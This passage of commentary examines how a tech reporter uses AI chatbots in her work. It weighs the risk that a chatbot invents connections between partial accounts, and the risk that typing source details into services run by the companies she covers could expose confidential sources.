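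The Data Center Frontier article fits that division of labor, though it is only one case. It discloses that OpenAI's GPT-5 helped create parts of it, but not which parts. Reporters in the room asked the questions that Huang answered.

Gardizy's "never" may be too strong, however, because original reporting includes more than interviews. SynMax found the delays in Shackelford County from satellite images, without needing anyone's trust. AI can search images, permits and company filings for things that no one has reported, and will probably do more of it. Her claim is stronger for reporting that depends on sources, because an employee who risks a job by describing internal documents wants to know who is listening and whether that person will keep a promise.

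That is also why her second use of AI is riskier than her first. A chatbot asked to connect partial accounts may fill a gap with something plausible, and a reporter who has read the result may then interpret what the next source says as confirming it. Going back to the sources would catch some of these errors, but only if the reporter remembers which connections the chatbot added.

Confidentiality is the bigger problem. The company that runs an online chatbot receives the text users type and may store it, and a court can order the company to hand over stored text. Even without names, a few details can identify a source if only a handful of people knew them. Gardizy did not tell Uva what she enters, whether she removes identifying details, or what privacy terms apply to her accounts, so there is no evidence that she has exposed anyone. But the concern is greater for her than for most reporters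 because the two chatbots she named belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, and she covers both companies.
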